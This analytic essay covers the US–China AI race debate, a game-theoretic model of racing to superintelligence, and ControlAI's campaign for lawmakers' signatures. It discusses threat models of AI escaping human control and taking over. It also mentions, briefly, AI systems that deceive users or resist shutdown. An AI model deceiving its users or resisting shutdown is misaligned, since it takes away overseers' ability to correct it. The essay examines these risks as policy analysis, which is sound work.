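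He thought China would be formidable "if and when" its government recognized the importance of AGI, but he did not say it was already racing. He argued that China could already make adequate chips, had built new generating capacity in a decade roughly equal to total US capacity, and could steal the important algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He wanted those laboratories secured immediately.

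Aschenbrenner's argument about safety starts from the same fear as MIRI's. He expected a dangerous period in which AI systems would rapidly improve their successors. He thought a country two months ahead of its rival would rush through that period without any precautions. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by stopping for six months or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research.

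He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments worried enough about AI to sign one would also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent, so each would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the others to break it too. He contrasted this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so that neither could gain much by secretly building more. A world with no warheads, he argued, would be far less stable, because the first country to cheat would dominate. He therefore wanted the United States to negotiate once it was clearly going to win, offering China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting rules against proliferation.

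This is a serious objection to MIRI's plan, but it assumes that a country that cheats will be able to control what it builds. If it can't, it gains nothing by cheating. The plan to use a lead for safety work would also be hard for a government to carry out. Officials who have heard for years that every month could decide their country's survival would have to give up six months, at the most tense moment, on the advice of their engineers. They would also need to know how far ahead they were, and a rival would have good reason to hide its progress.

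That October, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had signed the one-sentence extinction statement 17 months earlier, made a gentler version of the case. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine and poor countries, but he saw no strong reason to expect that it would favor democracy or peace. He thought AI could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. His "current guess" was that democracies should form a coalition, which he called an entente, and gain a clear lead by securing their supply chains, scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with any country that supported it. Eventually, its adversaries would be better off giving up the competition. If all went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991",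 with democracies permanently dominant.

Anthropic repeated both parts of this position in a statement after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, saying that the need for democracies to keep the lead, the risks of AI, and the coming economic disruption all deserved more attention. Amodei later worried more openly about what a lead might do to the countries that held it. The Decoder reported that his central demand in a 2026 essay was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

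### The argument reaches the White House

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to race to AGI. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post in January 2025, the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Wang used the ad to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War" and included a link to a five-point plan for doing so.

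The Trump administration published its own plan, titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. Mary Ford summarized the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), written for the legal site Lawfare. Trump wrote in the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that breakthroughs could reshape the global balance of power, and that achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" was a national security imperative. He also said in a speech, quoted in the essay *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, that America had started the AI race and was going to win it.

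Trump's opening statement mentions the advantage but not the danger. Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted a lead partly so that the leader could be careful, but a politician can easily argue for the lead and leave out the caution. This does not prove that their essays shaped the plan. Washington had many older reasons to compete with China, and dominance in AI could mean selling the most chips and having the best models in ordinary use, rather than building superintelligence.

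In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander later accepted that anyone who believes in superintelligence should care a great deal about who gets it first. But he thought safety rules would affect the race so little that nobody could be sure whether the effect was positive or negative. His argument helps defend modest regulation but not a ban, because the leading country would lose its whole lead under a ban unless the others stopped too.

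### Tegmark's reply and the trust dilemma

Max Tegmark of FLI answered Amodei the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He called the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one builds it, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. He argued that if the West scaled up quickly, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would cut corners on safety. He expected even AGI, which is less capable than superintelligence, to take over by default.

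Tegmark's reply depends entirely on his claim that people will be able to build AGI before they can control it. He had run a safety research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since 2017, and thought it highly unlikely that anyone would solve the control problem in time if companies simply kept scaling. He challenged anybody who disagreed to publish a plan. He noted that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also accepted that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and differed only in predicting that they would not lose control. The lack of a plan is a good reason to doubt that prediction, but it will not persuade a builder who expects to work one out during a two-year lead.

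Tegmark proposed instead to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards in its own interest, as countries do for drugs and aircraft. A company that wanted to sell AGI would have to give a quantitative guarantee of safety. He compared this to the approval of jet engines, whose permitted failure rate is below 0.0001% per hour. Since no company could give such a guarantee, AGI would be delayed. Once the United States and China had each adopted standards, they could press everyone else to follow.

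One of Tegmark's readers objected that winning required an agreement, not just staying out of the race, and that treaties on nuclear weapons and the climate had gone badly. Another thought the real dispute was whether losing control of AI was worse than permanent authoritarian rule. This reader cited Amodei's own estimate of a 5 to 25% chance of an AI catastrophe, and guessed that he put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Although the second figure was only a guess, the reader had raised a point Tegmark had passed over, that a person can fear AI a great deal and still fear losing to China more. Tegmark later described a camp within AI safety that wanted to "Race to superintelligence safely" because somebody was going to build it anyway. Altman had reasoned in much the same way in his 2015 email to Musk.

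In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024) argued against a race to superintelligence without asking supporters of racing to accept Tegmark's pessimism. They started from the supporters' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understood this and wanted above all to survive. They then argued that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

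If superintelligence can neutralize a nuclear deterrent, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A limited attack on data centers or chip factories, by hackers or with conventional weapons, might look less risky than waiting. A machine able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Only a very sudden jump in ability would give a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and in theory, loss of control is most likely during a sudden jump. Whoever controlled the machine would also have overwhelming power at home, and American democracy would probably not survive that. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* also set misalignment aside and argued on geopolitical grounds against winning.

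Katzke and Futerman concluded that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone held back and will race only if it expects the others to, so a trustworthy inspection system can resolve the dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it knew the others had stopped. Katzke and Futerman thought inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, and that verification has historically worked under such conditions. That seems optimistic, because the largest AI projects are also commercial products. MIRI's later draft agreement had to deal with the same difficulty.

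### Deterrence instead of victory

In March 2025 Wang, who had just run advertising calling for victory, made a different proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They too regarded superintelligence as an enormously valuable strategic asset, but they criticized calls to seize a monopoly through it. They expected that any country that came close to a monopoly would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project.

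They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Governments can already threaten each other's AI projects, for example with cyberattacks. A government that knows a bid for dominance would invite such an attack has little reason to make the bid. They denied advocating attacks, and said they were describing a situation that might soon exist and suggesting how to keep it stable.

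Deterrence requires much less trust than a treaty, because each side relies on its own ability to sabotage the other. Three months earlier, Katzke and Futerman had described the same threat of attack as a likely cause of war. Aschenbrenner also expected tremendous incentives to strike first. These writers roughly agree that governments would want to attack or sabotage their rivals, but disagree about whether fear of this would prevent war.

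*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defends deterrence as a better choice than racing because it slows both sides, but warns that it could lead to military escalation and would probably delay AI progress rather than end it. If governments protected their projects well enough against hacking and other sabotage, they could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the laboratories, because the security that protects algorithms from theft also removes the milder ways of stopping a reckless project.

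### A two-country game

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates when fear of superintelligence would stop a race. Two countries each choose whether to race or stop. If both stop, each gets 0. If one races alone and keeps control of what it builds, it gains W = 10 and the other loses D = 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. But whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it with probability p, and then both countries lose L = 100.

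A country that races alone has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pL. This is worse than a mutual stop, which is worth 0, only if p is greater than W/(W + L), which is 10/110 or about 9%. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out and each can expect −100p. A country that stops while the other races can expect −(1 − p)D − pL. The table gives the results for three cases. In the last column, a second racer doubles the risk.

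| This country | The other country | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 20%, or 40% if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Stops | 4.5 | −12 | −12 |
| Stops | Races | −14.5 | −28 | −28 |
| Races | Races | −5 | −20 | −40 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether the other stops (4.5 against 0) or races (−5 against −14.5), so both race and end up worse off than if both had stopped. A government can therefore sincerely believe in that chance of catastrophe and still race. The estimate of 5 to 25% that Tegmark's reader attributed to Amodei includes values above and below the 9% threshold, though the threshold would change if the prizes and losses were different.

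At 20%, the game becomes the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. Racing alone now yields −12, so if both countries have stopped, neither wants to start again. But if one country is racing, the other does better by racing too (−20) than by stopping (−28), because stopping doesn't protect it from its rival's machine, while racing gives it an even chance of winning if control holds.

The same reasoning applies at any p below 100%. If the rival races, racing is better than standing aside by 10(1 − p). At 100% the two choices are equally bad, so a government certain that nobody can control superintelligence would have no reason either to race or to stop while its rival continued. In this game, that belief would not end a race without some assurance about the other side. The game ignores the cost of racing, which would give such a government a reason to stop.

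As p rises, a country needs less assurance that the other will stop before it should stop too. At p = 10%, it should stop only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will. That threshold falls to 40% at p = 20%, and to a little over 10% at p = 50%. Each public promise to win makes it harder for the other country to be that sure. A Chinese official who reads an American plan called "Winning the Race" will not think American restraint very likely, whatever "AI" means in the plan.

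In the game so far, a second racer adds no danger. Tegmark and Aschenbrenner both thought that it would, because rivals in a close race cut corners. Suppose that the risk is 20% with one racer and 40% with two. Racing against a racer now yields −40, while stopping still yields −28, so stopping is best whatever the other country does. Any risk above 28% with two racers gives the same result. Tegmark's hope that each country would restrain its own companies out of self-interest makes sense in this version of the game, but much less sense in the previous one.

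The result depends on how bad a government thinks losing the race would be. If it considers permanent authoritarian rule under its rival as bad as losing control, D is also 100. Stopping while the rival races then yields −100, but joining the race yields −67 even with the doubled risk, so racing is still the better choice.

The game changes again if racing alone is less risky than racing together. If p is 5% for one racer and 20% for two, each country wants to race if the other stops (4.5 against 0) and to stop if the other races (−14.5 against −20). Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side benefits from convincing the other that it will not swerve. Aschenbrenner's plan is close to this, since he wanted the United States to get so far ahead that China would see it could not win and accept a deal.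 The plan is dangerous if both governments adopt it.

### The published model of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had studied corner-cutting more carefully a decade earlier in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

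A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. When no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en) in equilibrium, or complete safety if that number is 1 or more.

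For example, if µ = 2 and enmity is at its maximum (e = 1), two teams will both choose complete safety and there will be no disaster, while five teams will each choose s = 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. If the five teams' enmity halves, so does their temptation to cut corners, and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. The paper suggested building trust and merging projects.

Their more surprising result was that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of µ and e, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions to stay ahead. The paper argued in 2013 that real teams were effectively ignorant of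 their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was. Companies now publish test scores with every major model, so they are probably closer to the more dangerous case in which teams know each other's capabilities.

This doesn't mean that inspections would be harmful, because Armstrong and colleagues were considering information about who is ahead, whereas a treaty needs information about whether anyone is still racing. But an inspector could hardly learn one without learning something about the other. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder to achieve.

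Their model gives some support to Aschenbrenner. When every team's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to complete safety. A bigger lead therefore makes the leader more cautious, but greater enmity makes it less so. If a campaign to beat China doubles both the lead and the enmity, the leader will be no more careful than before.

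The two-country game includes the option to stop. In *Racing to the Precipice*, some team always builds the AI, and the only question is how carefully. That model also assumes that a team taking every precaution is certain to succeed, which MIRI and Tegmark deny. It can therefore represent a careless builder who ruins things for everyone, but not a technology that even the most careful builder can't control. The two-country game allows for that danger, but treats p as fixed regardless of how much safety work each country does.

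Both models also leave out much that matters in practice, including sabotage, companies that resist their own governments, and the chance to renegotiate as evidence comes in. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that real teams might differ in their hostility toward one another and have uncertain knowledge of one another, and that a race might unfold gradually. For campaigners, the most important omission is disagreement about the danger itself, because in both models everyone knows and accepts the same odds.

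Suppose instead that one country believes p is 5% and the other believes it is 20%, with no extra danger from a second racer. The optimist will race whatever the other does. The pessimist would prefer that both stop, but it expects the optimist to race, so it races too, because racing is worth −20 to it and stopping alone is worth −28. If the pessimist also believes that a second racer would raise the risk to 40%, it will stop, and the optimist will carry on alone. In either case, a campaign that persuades only one of the two governments does not bring about a halt.

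## ControlAI's campaign for lawmakers' signatures since November 2024

In late 2024 hardly any legislators anywhere had publicly called superintelligence a danger. ControlAI began in Britain, where it had no contacts in Parliament. Its earlier work, listed in *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), included recommendations for the Bletchley Park AI summit and campaigns on the EU's AI Act and on deepfakes. Its staff now offered British lawmakers private briefings on the risk of human extinction and asked each to sign a short public statement. By July 2026 more than 125 had signed.

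### Why ControlAI asked for signatures

In October 2024 ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and three co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan based on the claim that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than humans. The plan aimed to solve this problem for at least 20 years. *A Narrow Path* called for countries to coordinate and warned that it would be dangerous for anyone to impose a solution unilaterally, whereas Aschenbrenner had wanted the United States to win the race and then set the terms.

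ControlAI then wrote briefs on what individual countries could do immediately. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* summarizes the proposals. Governments would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, along with precursors such as AI that can hack or automate AI research. Companies would need a license for advanced AI and would have to show, before running a system, that it would not use forbidden capabilities.

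The Direct Institutional Plan is ControlAI's method for getting such policies adopted. Campaigners explain the danger and the proposed laws to everyone with a role in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a position. ControlAI called the plan "simple, obvious even" and said nobody had genuinely tried it. In *Designing the DIP*, it criticized existing plans for dealing with only parts of the problem, and for doing so "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically".

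In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Miotti (2026) explained why raising awareness had to come first. When ControlAI started, virtually nobody was making the extinction argument directly to lawmakers. Preventing superintelligence will require money, political will and diplomatic leverage, and he thinks countries will not commit these unless they are deeply convinced of the danger. Once a critical mass of countries takes superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war, he expects them to be able to ban it at home and agree on international controls, with inspections and sanctions like those used against nuclear proliferation.

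Miotti thinks middle powers are well placed to join this coalition, which is why Britain seemed worth the effort. But Britain, Canada and Germany cannot inspect an American or Chinese data center without permission. Their sanctions might make racing more expensive, though they would be reluctant to sanction the United States. ControlAI responds that each country that acts makes a global restriction more likely. This is probably true, but most of the work needed to achieve that restriction would remain.

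ControlAI asks for a public signature because it wants the danger to become common knowledge, meaning that people know about it and know that others know too. An MP who privately worries about superintelligence but expects colleagues to laugh will probably keep quiet. Seeing a hundred colleagues' names on a list can change that expectation, even if the list doesn't alter anyone's views on AI.

### From cold email to public signature

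Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she wrote that she first looked for lawmakers already interested in AI. This was slow and reached few people, so she also contacted others without an introduction, and more agreed to meet than she had expected. When they didn't reply, she followed up "relentlessly", because she thought success often depended on being at the top of an inbox at the right moment, and she says nobody got angry. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

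Briefings lasted about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting a speech. MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so their offices rarely had anyone who could read up on AI. Lawmakers liked being able to ask "silly questions". Several said technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

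García Martínez then asked the lawmaker to support the campaign statement, and ControlAI listed those who agreed on its website, where other lawmakers could see their names. In her second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she wrote that the first signatures were the hardest to get because early signers had no colleagues to point to. After about ten, the total grew in proportion to the number of briefings. After 40 or 50, signers began introducing ControlAI to other lawmakers, and meetings became easier to arrange.

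ControlAI also helps members of the public write to their representatives. It recruits them through a newsletter with more than 200,000 readers and through videos made with online creators. Miotti reported 14 such videos by January 2026, with creators who had over 20 million subscribers combined. More than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages.

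These messages probably account for few of the British signatures. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, says lawmakers support the campaign partly because they have received thousands of messages "from people like you". But *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a friendly assessment that the writer lgonza and a co-author posted in May 2026, estimated that British subscribers' emails had directly produced only five to ten signatures. The emails may have helped more with getting meetings, since García Martínez says they made MPs more aware of the issue.

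### What persuaded lawmakers and what did not

When García Martínez told MPs that AI might cause human extinction, she quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 and handed them the list of people who had signed it. She had found that MPs would otherwise ask how AI could do this, and she did not think a policy adviser from a campaign group had the authority to answer convincingly. Lawmakers would read down the list and sometimes remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She could then explain what had worried the signatories.

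She began her explanation with the phrase "AI is grown, not built", meaning that engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing it line by line. Lawmakers were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to. She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety before the public uses them.

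Newspaper articles also helped, and lawmakers often asked to keep them. Polls helped with some lawmakers. She kept the arguments short and memorable because anyone who signed would later have to defend the decision without her there.

García Martínez found that jargon did not work, and neither did describing an AI that schemes against its developers before explaining how AI systems gain abilities nobody programmed. Everyday experience with AI was another obstacle. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian told her that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. She suggests responding to this by asking whether boards always prevent harm. After another lawmaker interrupted to ask what they could do about the problem, she began bringing up practical steps earlier in the conversation.

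Some lawmakers suspected that company heads were exaggerating AI's power to attract investment. She answered that the warnings also came from scientists such as Bengio and Hinton, and from employees who had risked losing valuable shares by speaking out. She added that Hinton had left Google to speak freely. This is a good answer to the suspicion about motives, but it doesn't show that the warnings are correct.

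Others were defeatist and asked how governments could manage a technology this powerful if they couldn't get videos of suicides off the internet. She replied that this was why they had to act before the technology was released, since nobody could uninvent it afterwards. Her reply is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that governments are capable of acting. A similar doubt about governments' ability to act had helped persuade Altman to start OpenAI.

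Lawmakers' reactions depended more on their background than on their party, although she had expected Conservative and Labour politicians to react differently. It mattered, for example, whether they knew some computer science or had worked on environmental problems that require international cooperation. She advises campaigners to give every party the same message, because lawmakers will notice if it changes.

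All of this is one experienced advocate's judgment. García Martínez did not test one pitch against another, and lawmakers who accept a meeting with ControlAI are probably more open to its message than those who ignore its emails. But she did allow for politeness by judging meetings on whether people then signed, introduced a colleague or offered to sponsor an event, since parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time.

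### What the signers endorsed

The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Signers acknowledge this warning without stating it in their own voice, though most presumably take it seriously. They then praise specialized AI for its benefits to growth and public services, agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

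When ControlAI first showed this text to staffers and MPs, they all said that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez was discouraged and at times believed them, but she did not want to change the message of leading AI experts, who describe the risk as one of extinction. ControlAI kept the word, and lawmakers signed. It surely helped that the signers were quoting somebody else and asking the government to keep a promise it had already made, so an MP from the governing party could sign without rebelling.

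The sentence about security is the strongest part of the British text, but it doesn't address whether anyone could control superintelligence. A lawmaker could sign because they expect superintelligence to escape human control, or because they expect China to build it first and use it against Britain. A lawmaker with the second concern might conclude that Britain's allies should hurry to build it. The number of signatures therefore can't show how many British lawmakers have accepted the message that superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

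The British signers also did not ask for a ban. Duleba had refused to soften MIRI's message, but ControlAI kept the alarming word and made a more moderate request. García Martínez compares policy work to construction, in which a builder protects the structure and does not lose the permit by insisting on a particular windowsill. She writes that the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that ControlAI talked to lawmakers more about a ban as they understood the issue better.

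ControlAI has never hidden that it wants a ban on superintelligence, but its publicity makes it easy to overlook that the statement lawmakers signed asks for less. When the campaign passed 100 signatures in December 2025, Miotti said that countries should prohibit the development of superintelligence. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* printed his remark directly after the statement's milder request. ControlAI's home page also calls for a prohibition a little above the number of British supporters, and a hurried reader would conclude that all of them want one. Some do, and García Martínez reports that MPs called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles that December.

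The signers who have explained their support hold different views. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, warned in an endorsement of the campaign that unsafe superintelligence could be catastrophic and wrote that "control must come first", which seems to allow building it once the control problem is solved. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, that companies were racing toward something they admitted could be an existential threat. She also complained that Britain was being left behind and said that success would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". These views are compatible, since a country can develop useful AI without building superintelligence, but the fear of being left behind also helps keep a race going.

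ControlAI asked for more in Canada. Those who sign its Canadian *Campaign Statement* want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence, rather than ban it alone. According to the statement, experts have warned that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". That is stronger than the text those experts signed in 2023, which named both risks as priorities but did not claim they were equally large.

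The Canadian text also defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability, whereas the more usual definition compares an AI's abilities with those of humans. Under ControlAI's definition, a fairly narrow system that was extremely good at hacking and at evading its operators might count as superintelligent, while a far more intelligent system that people could reliably control would not. Signers therefore agree that countries should prohibit AI that can escape oversight, but they don't necessarily think every AI smarter than humans would escape it.

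The English version of ControlAI's German page uses almost the same text as the Canadian page, with "Protecting Germans" in place of "Protecting Canadians". On it, ControlAI still asks Canada to negotiate the prohibition and invites members of the House of Lords to sign. The only supporter named, Matthias David Mieves, presumably wants Germany to seek a prohibition, but the English text before his name is about Canada. ControlAI seems to have copied its other pages without finishing the changes, so the page is poor evidence of what any German politician has endorsed.

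### How many lawmakers heard the argument and how many signed

In August 2026, ControlAI reported having briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Fewer than half that number had signed a statement.

| Country | Lawmakers briefed | Lawmakers who signed | What the signers asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Over 150 | Over 125 (July 2026) | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
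| Canada | Over 120 | Over 30 (June 2026) | An international prohibition |
| Germany | No separate figure | 1 named | An international prohibition |
| United States | 18, plus staff at over 90 congressional offices (May 2026) | None reported | Not applicable |

The Guardian's *Scores of UK parliamentarians join call to regulate most powerful AI systems* (2025) reported in December that the first hundred or so British lawmakers to sign included MPs, peers, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. When the total reached 125 on 5 May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7 percent, had therefore signed. The devolved members cannot vote on an AI bill at Westminster. Scotland and Wales held elections two days later, so some signatories may no longer be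 lawmakers.

The total looks reliable, because ControlAI publishes the names. An undated version of its list contains 120 different people, including 32 from the devolved legislatures, which fits the breakdown from May.

New signatures seem to have slowed, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". If one in three of the 70 or so parliamentarians she had briefed by mid-May 2025 had signed, the campaign had around 25 names by then. It gained roughly 75 more in the next seven months and about 25 in the five months after that, and ControlAI was still reporting "over 125" in August 2026. The most sympathetic lawmakers probably signed first, and ControlAI's staff had also started spending time on debates and amendments.

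At first, about one in three lawmakers signed after a briefing from ControlAI. The rate later rose to about 48.5 percent, not counting those who signed before their meeting or by email without one. Dividing 125 signatures by 150 briefings therefore overstates the share of lawmakers who sign after hearing the argument. At 48.5 percent, the 160 or so meetings that ControlAI had held by May would have produced about 78 signatures, which would mean that nearly 50 lawmakers signed without a briefing first. This fits García Martínez's account of support spreading from colleague to colleague, but it also means that many signers had probably not heard the full argument when they signed.

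ControlAI launched the Canadian statement days before the federal government released its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI's Canadian page lists 12 individuals from several parties, plus one entry by the MP Martin Champoux on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. If more than 30 people support the statement, most of them joined through that one entry. A party's endorsement may be worth more than its members' separate signatures, but it does not show that ControlAI briefed and persuaded each of them.

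Only about a tenth as many Canadian lawmakers signed individually as ControlAI had briefed. A prohibition may be much harder to sell than regulation, but timing could also have contributed to the low number. Most of the Canadian briefings took place before the statement came out, and British signers had more than a year to come forward.

### The comparison with eight British campaigns

In a post, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment in Britain with that of eight other campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff, and ControlAI commented on the draft. They disclosed all this at the top of the post as a potential conflict of interest, and mentioned no payment. Their figures for ControlAI came from its annual report, website and staff.

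They chose well-known, fairly successful campaigns that differed in method and size. For each one they estimated the speed of recruitment, the number of staff recruiting parliamentarians, and any initial advantages, such as founders with political connections, famous supporters or existing public sympathy. They concluded that ControlAI, which had started with none of these advantages, was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns, having recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three full-time advisers.

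Several of the campaigns are hard to compare with ControlAI's. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected pledges from local councillors, Greenpeace collected them from voters, and Results UK, an international development charity, counts membership of parliamentary groups built up over 40 years. The People's Pledge, the Big Ask and Zero Hour are better comparisons because they asked national politicians to put their names to a political demand. The last column of this table shows lgonza's figures for MPs only, divided by the length of each campaign.

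| Campaign | Signers | Period | All signers per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 MPs, peers and devolved members | 16 months | 94 | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | About 118 | About 118 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 45 | About 35 |

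Counting only MPs, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. The comparison measures ControlAI's rate from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began briefing parliamentarians in September and did so systematically from November. The rate falls to about 83 a year if measured from November and 75 if measured from September.

ControlAI's record is still impressive, given how strange its subject was. Before it began, lgonza and the co-author could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. The People's Pledge, by contrast, campaigned for a referendum that 61 percent of the public already wanted, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. But García Martínez credits outside events with some of ControlAI's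 progress, particularly the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. A campaign with the same staff and methods would probably have been much harder to start in 2022.

### Whether signatures bring influence

The 412 names Friends of the Earth gathered for its Big Ask campaign were on an early day motion, which MPs risk almost nothing by signing. By lgonza's standards this was a weaker commitment than ControlAI's statement, yet the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and it became law in 2008. The campaign had also persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and brought together more than 100 organizations. Public demand for a policy may therefore matter more than how many lawmakers sign a statement or how strongly it commits them. The two writers say that direct briefings are not necessarily the best method overall,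 and that the campaigns behind the climate law and the EU referendum also had deep public support.

They also counted meetings with ministers about AI. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, the AI industry had at least 530 documented meetings, and ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else 8.7 to 1. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than all the non-industry groups combined, and ControlAI had none.

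This is evidence that the campaign has mostly reached people who do not decide British policy, at least as much as it is evidence of how hard ControlAI's task was, which is how the writers present it. A backbencher or a peer can sign the statement with very little effort or risk, but ministers control most of what becomes law. ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office and given it a draft bill, and its signers have raised superintelligence in debates and proposed an amendment. Those are better signs of influence than the number of names, because the signers did something that took effort. Even so, the writers do not estimate how much a signature changes the risk of extinction. They base their conclusion that more money for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce that risk on a study of how fast lawmakers signed.

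García Martínez has also heard some researchers complain that advocacy only repeats other people's findings. She answers that lawmakers ask hard policy questions, some of which her team has had to think about for months, and that even excellent papers seldom reach people who have no time to look for them. She cites an estimate that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, though the ratio matters less to her than the principle. Her case is strongest for basic facts. Many lawmakers did not know that AI developers cannot fully explain their own systems, and they would not have learned it from another research paper.

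People sympathetic to the campaign have also wondered whether politicians who sign are worried about extinction or just about AI in general. Someone who often talks to Samuel Buteau, who runs ControlAI's work in Canada, says Buteau has deliberately tried to stop a politician from confusing extinction with other problems. Similarly, ControlAI says that in the United States it does not support measures such as data-center moratoriums, because they do not address extinction. The British statement's request for regulation is broad, which makes it easier to confuse extinction with other problems.

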